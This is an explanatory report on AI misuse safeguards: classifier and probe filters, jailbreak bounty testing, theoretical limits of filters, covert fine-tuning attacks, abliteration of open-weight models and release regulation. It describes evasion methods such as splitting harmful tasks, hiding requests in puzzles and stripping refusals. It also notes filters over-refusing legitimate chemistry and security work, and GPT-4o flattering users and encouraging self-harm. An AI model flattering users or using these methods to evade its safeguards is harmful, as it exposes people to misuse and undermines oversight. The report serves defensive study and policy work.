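The team first tested a strict prototype. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works for most harmful questions on a subject, and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 actively took part, together spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report seemed to succeed at first, but it had benefited from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer.

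But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many requests for a commercial service. To make it practical, the team expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the filter. The new version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% when the guarded model ran without filters. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the service took 23.7% more computing.

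The 0.38 points correspond to about 19 conversations, so the figure is rough. It also depends on how much the rules cover. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when the team applied it to the prototype's broader rules, which included biological and nuclear weapons.

Another comparison used a sample of the prompts people had written to attack the prototype. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against the normal model, so safety training alone made hardly any difference against people trying to get around it. An input filter lowered the rate to 2%, and both filters together lowered it to 0.5%. The rates were low even without guardrails because many attackers had reworded their questions until the questions were mostly harmless.

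### Cheaper filters that read the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the older design could miss harmful content when the evidence was split between the request and the answer. The disguises that worked also tended to make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The researchers expected attackers to find disguises that harmed performance less, so they replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request.

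This cost 50% more than the older filters. To save money, they put a cheaper filter in front, which passes suspicious exchanges on to the expensive one instead of refusing them. The first filter can raise many false alarms, because each one only uses some extra computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers similar filters at Google, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in pictures.

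In the final version, the low-compute filter is a probe, a linear readout of the guarded model's own activations. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a Google model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs 377,000 operations per token. A small separate filter with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

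They also changed the loss so that the probe is not penalised for failing to predict harm from a harmless opening. Each token now counts in proportion to $e^{z/\tau}$, where $z$ is the probe's score averaged over that token and the few before it, and $\tau$ is a constant. A score of 0 means even odds that the exchange is harmful. With $\tau = 1$ and no averaging, the first token in the example above would get 0.5% of the weight and the last 88%.

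If the probe's score is high enough, a separate filter reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

$$
z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{filter}}
$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the filter gives it −3. The weighted sum is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, which is below a threshold of 0, so the user would get the answer. Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes.

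In the table, an attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions and each of those answers was at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. Costs are relative to those of the older filters.

| System | Cost of filtering | Serious failures found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
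| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system certainly takes less compute to run, but the evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. At the older filters' failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the 0.05% of traffic refused with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own figure for the older type of system is 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

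Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who the testers are. Nobody in the paid testing programme found one for the system with two separate filters, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### A small error rate and millions of requests

Very few people ask for help with weapons, so even a good filter blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. In an invented example, a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that uses little compute flags 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. A second filter, which uses more compute, then blocks 96% of the flagged harmful requests and 1% of the flagged harmless ones. Together, they block about 950 harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones a day.

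| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged by the cheap filter | 990 | about 5,000,000 |
| Blocked by the expensive filter | about 950 | about 50,000 |

The system wrongly blocks only one harmless request in 2,000, yet about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. An automatic rule that closed an account after one block would therefore punish mostly innocent people. The developer would need to have a person review the cases or wait for a pattern of blocked requests from the same account.

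The errors are also spread unevenly. If half of the 50,000 wrong refusals fell on 500,000 requests about chemistry, the model would wrongly refuse one chemistry request in 20, but only one in about 4,000 of the rest. A chemistry laboratory that uses the model all day would then be refused often, despite the low average rate. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrong refusals for chemistry questions.

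### What theory says about filters

A filter can miss a harmful task when each part of the task is harmless. For example, if a school's tutoring assistant refuses to write essays, a pupil can ask it for the causes of the French Revolution, then for an outline, then for help with one sentence after another. The assistant should answer each request, but the pupil ends up with an essay. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that any filter that judges each exchange by itself has this weakness.

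The argument assumes that the user can divide the task and combine the answers correctly. Experts often can, but they need less help. The argument also assumes that nobody connects the requests. A developer is more likely to connect them if it reviews the whole account, though the user can spread the questions over several accounts or ask an open-weight model some of them.

Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model of how much protection a partly effective filter gives. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If a project has ten steps and the user needs a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the user tries each one only once. If the user could retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, the figure would rise to $0.84^{10}$, or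 17%. So the filter protects much better when the developer also watches for repeated attempts.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that no program can correctly judge the meaning of every possible output. The proof relies on the fact that a language model can write programs and transform text, and it resembles the classic proof that no program can predict what every other program will do. It rules out a filter that never makes mistakes, but a real filter can block whatever it cannot interpret, which causes more false alarms. For example, Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to block requests that try to set up a secret code.

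Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Cryptographers can lock a message in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve. If the model can do that much computing and the filter can't, the filter cannot tell a request that hides something harmful from a harmless one. Their proof assumes that these puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the model would solve one and act on the message inside. It shows that for some models, no filter that uses much less computing than the model is reliable, but not how often the filters on today's models fail.

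This is a problem for developers, since a filter is only practical if it uses much less computing than the model. Probes may avoid this problem. The theorem concerns filters outside the model, whereas a probe reads activations that the model has already computed, including any produced by unlocking a hidden message. A probe could still fail to detect the harm.

### Fine-tuning as a service

Developers that let customers fine-tune a hosted model give up part of their control over it. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer gets a private version of the model without holding the weights. But the customer's examples change those weights, which can weaken refusals or bring back hidden abilities, as it did with the memorised novels in GPT-4o and Gemini.

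The obvious safeguard is to screen the examples customers upload, which should stop plainly harmful ones. Screening does much less to prevent accidental damage, because even carefully chosen harmless examples can weaken refusals. It also doesn't reliably stop an attacker who prepares the data carefully. Halawi and colleagues showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) that examples that look harmless individually can together teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

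The developer runs the training, so it can also limit the number of training steps, add its own safety examples or use Qi and colleagues' protection for the first few tokens of the answer. None of these measures guarantees that the refusals survive, so the developer should still test each new version before the customer can use it.

Filters on requests and answers also stay in place, as Gemini's recitation filter did, because changing the model does not change a separate filter. A probe is less certain to keep working, because it reads activations that fine-tuning may have shifted. The internal signal for harm that Zhao and colleagues studied mostly survived fine-tuning, but a developer would have to check this for every customer's version.

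### The filters on current models

Developers now describe filters as one of several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers safety training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, still describes such protections as being at an early stage.

For Fable 5, Anthropic gave its filters a wider safety margin than for earlier models, so they block more harmless and low-risk requests in case those are worse than they look. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic published a statement in June. In it, the company said that somebody probably would eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry. It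 aims to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and to detect them quickly.

Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went instead to Opus 4.8, an older model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests. Users who don't know about a downgrade may take a poor answer as evidence of what the best model can do. The filters on Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, though Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

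Anthropic also improved its testing. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all its bounty programme's participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed in October, after a comparison on the company's filters for biological weapons. This progress in finding faults does not mean that the filters have few of them.

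On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the announcement as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. In the essay, Amodei also argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

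The pause on general release ends when the filters are good enough for the particular model. Testers found one serious failure in Cunningham and colleagues' final system, and it took 30 hours of work. That may be enough protection for a model whose answers add little to what a textbook contains, but not for one that could guide a novice through an entire attack.

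## Deciding what to release and who may alter it

How strong a model's guardrails need to be depends on what the model could do without them. A developer preparing a release should therefore estimate those abilities first, then estimate how much the model would add to what people can already get elsewhere. The developer can use both estimates to choose a form of access, from a service for vetted customers to weights that anyone can download. If it publishes the weights, it has to plan for mistakes before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

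### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that a determined attacker would use an altered version. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

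OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger of the two gpt-oss models for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity.

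The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at the High level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered version matters because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On one test requiring long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused. The altered model outscored human experts, who got about 20%.

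On OpenAI's other biology tests, the altered model beat o3 on only one, by one point, and it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its mistakes were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

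OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in the main training, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. That was much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is little evidence against filtering in general.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases the release decision on whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group answered no to the first question. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the tests relevant to the second, and OpenAI released the weights.

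In their test, Wallace and colleagues did not alter the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already get and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they used fairly small training sets and simple software for running the model as an agent, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

### Choosing the right comparison

Wallace and colleagues warn that a developer who only compares a new model with its rivals can miss a gradual rise in danger. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, a model that scores 55 would seriously help an attacker, and each new release beats the last by four points. Each increase looks small, but the fourth release scores 56. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds to that of existing models.

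The comparison also depends on which rival models the developer chooses. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what someone could get from a jailbroken hosted model. This method is less convincing for the hosted models of 2026, because few people can get past the filters on their most dangerous abilities.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested AI models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

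The comparison with the American models understates what releasing Kimi K3 would add, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which the public cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A better comparison is GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at the time, which averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3 was well ahead of any model people could then download, though well behind the best hosted models.

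OpenAI's two questions still apply to the models of 2026, but the answers have changed. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model. Simulated attacks can be easier than real ones (the 32-step network, for example, had no active defenders), but a developer can no longer assume that an open model will fail every simulation.

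Attackers may not need a large budget either. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The model can already build working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), so someone who gets past its refusals doesn't have to teach it much. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

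### Choosing a form of access

If the tests come out badly, a developer can still share the model with selected people. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them under a licence that lets anyone alter and redistribute them. Two weeks is long enough to find some flaws, but probably too short for most organisations to install the fixes.

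A delay is also useful if the developer is willing to change its plans. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on its own servers on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes published their results on July 23, so the company could have read them and waited. Z.ai, by contrast, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8, too late to affect the release.

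Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. They point to OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with the larger gpt-oss model, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

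A developer who publishes weights should leave a wide margin for error. The model's abilities can come to exceed those measured at release, because other people will keep improving the software that runs it and will fine-tune it in ways the developer didn't try.

### How common altered models are

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in spring 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July. That figure includes models with other labels, such as "uncensored", so the two can't be compared to measure growth.

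These figures count uploads. A popular model can have many altered versions, including compressed copies of the same altered version, and some may have almost no users. The labels are also not always accurate. In one uploader's own tests, an "abliterated" version of GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

Still, altering a model has clearly become easier. It used to take a specialist, but software can now do it in minutes. Researchers at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska, found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those whose guardrails people removed by other methods. People who don't want to run an altered model themselves can rent one. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that began in September to sell subscriptions to open-weight models without guardrails.

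The evidence of harm is much thinner than one might expect from these numbers, partly because people run the models on their own computers, where nobody can see what they ask. NPR's examples are anecdotes, and neither shows that a model gave useful answers. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended abliteration software to a user who wanted help with scam calls.

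Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries about the encouragement altered models can give, as well as the information. Some respond to talk of a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further toward violence. Tests that score only how specific and convincing an answer is would not measure that encouragement.

The evidence is stronger for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

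Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the analyst Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious cyberattack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is only weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because victims often learn of an attack months later and may never find out which model the attacker used.

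### The dispute over open weights

Much of what researchers know about refusals comes from open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues, for example, needed access to the activations of 13 models to find their refusal directions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the practical advantages of open weights. An organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5.

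Open models also put pressure on prices. A full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5.

Refusals can also obstruct legitimate security work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. In such a case a guardrail slows only the defender. A programme for vetted users could solve this without open weights, if breach victims can join it quickly.

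Some supporters also object to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. The developer of one program for removing guardrails told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

Critics reply that these benefits come with an irreversible risk, which is growing because open models are catching up with hosted ones. AISI found that the leading open models of 2026 performed about as well in cybersecurity as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best hosted models before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

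AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The open model GLM-5.3 came close on one test. Blanco reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The test covers only one kind of task, and GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in Irregular's tests.

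The dispute also involves national security. *Red Lines* (2026), an American policy report, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to the US and counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable models with open weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open models whose cyber skills are close to those of the leading models. These arguments are hard to separate from commercial interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to hosted models that compete with free ones, while Z.ai presents its open model as protection for defenders. Even Andy Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

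The case against releasing a model depends heavily on how soon others will release one that is just as capable. If they are about to, withholding it gives defenders a few extra weeks at most and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful model. But if the developer is months ahead of every other open model, its decision largely determines when attackers get the ability. The case against release was therefore weak for gpt-oss in 2025. It is much stronger for a model that improves on existing open models as much as GLM-5.3 seems to have done.

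### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on the developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Every such developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act exempts developers of freely licensed open-weight models from much of the technical documentation, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". In that case, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

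A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 more specifically calls for developers of these models to build safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they will distribute the model. No trained refusal has withstood a determined attacker who has the weights, so an open-weight developer who follows the code would have to show that the model is safe enough without its refusals.

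The Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each weight that the model uses on that token. Many recent models use only some of their weights at a time, so a large model might use 30 billion. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take

$$
6 \times (3\times10^{10}) \times (3\times10^{13}) = 5.4\times10^{24}
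$$

operations, or about half the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model because of its abilities, but the presumption would not catch it.

People who alter someone else's model mostly fall outside these duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, they generally count as the developer of a new model only if the alteration used more than a third as much computing as training the original did, and abliteration uses almost none.

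The American system is voluntary. Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that, under an order of June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to cover, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access 30 days before release and share the model early with selected operators of critical infrastructure. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly gives the government no power to require a licence or advance approval. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered, because the tests concern cybersecurity.

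The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed its coverage of models as an open question in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner's title calls the system "de facto" licensing, which suggests that developers may not feel free to decline.

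Open-weight models from American companies are exempt, according to two reports published on August 5, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). If these reports are right, the review leaves out the models for which a month's warning would be most valuable, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. But on August 14, Axios reported that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Either way, Chinese developers have little reason to take part in a voluntary American framework.

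The content policy of Hugging Face, a website that distributes altered models, bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker. An abliterated model doesn't automatically break this rule, because it may have been designed only to stop refusing. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, including one whose creators claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. The company did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

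A strict policy would not stop a skilled criminal, who can alter a model at home or download an altered one elsewhere, but it could keep altered models away from people who would not go to that trouble. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, distinguishes between what determined criminals can do for themselves and what a popular website offers to everyone.

Hugging Face's rules don't apply to a company that rents out altered models from its own servers, like the $20 service. But a government that wanted to restrict access to these models could regulate such a company much more easily than a file on somebody's laptop, because the company has an operator, customer accounts and payment records.
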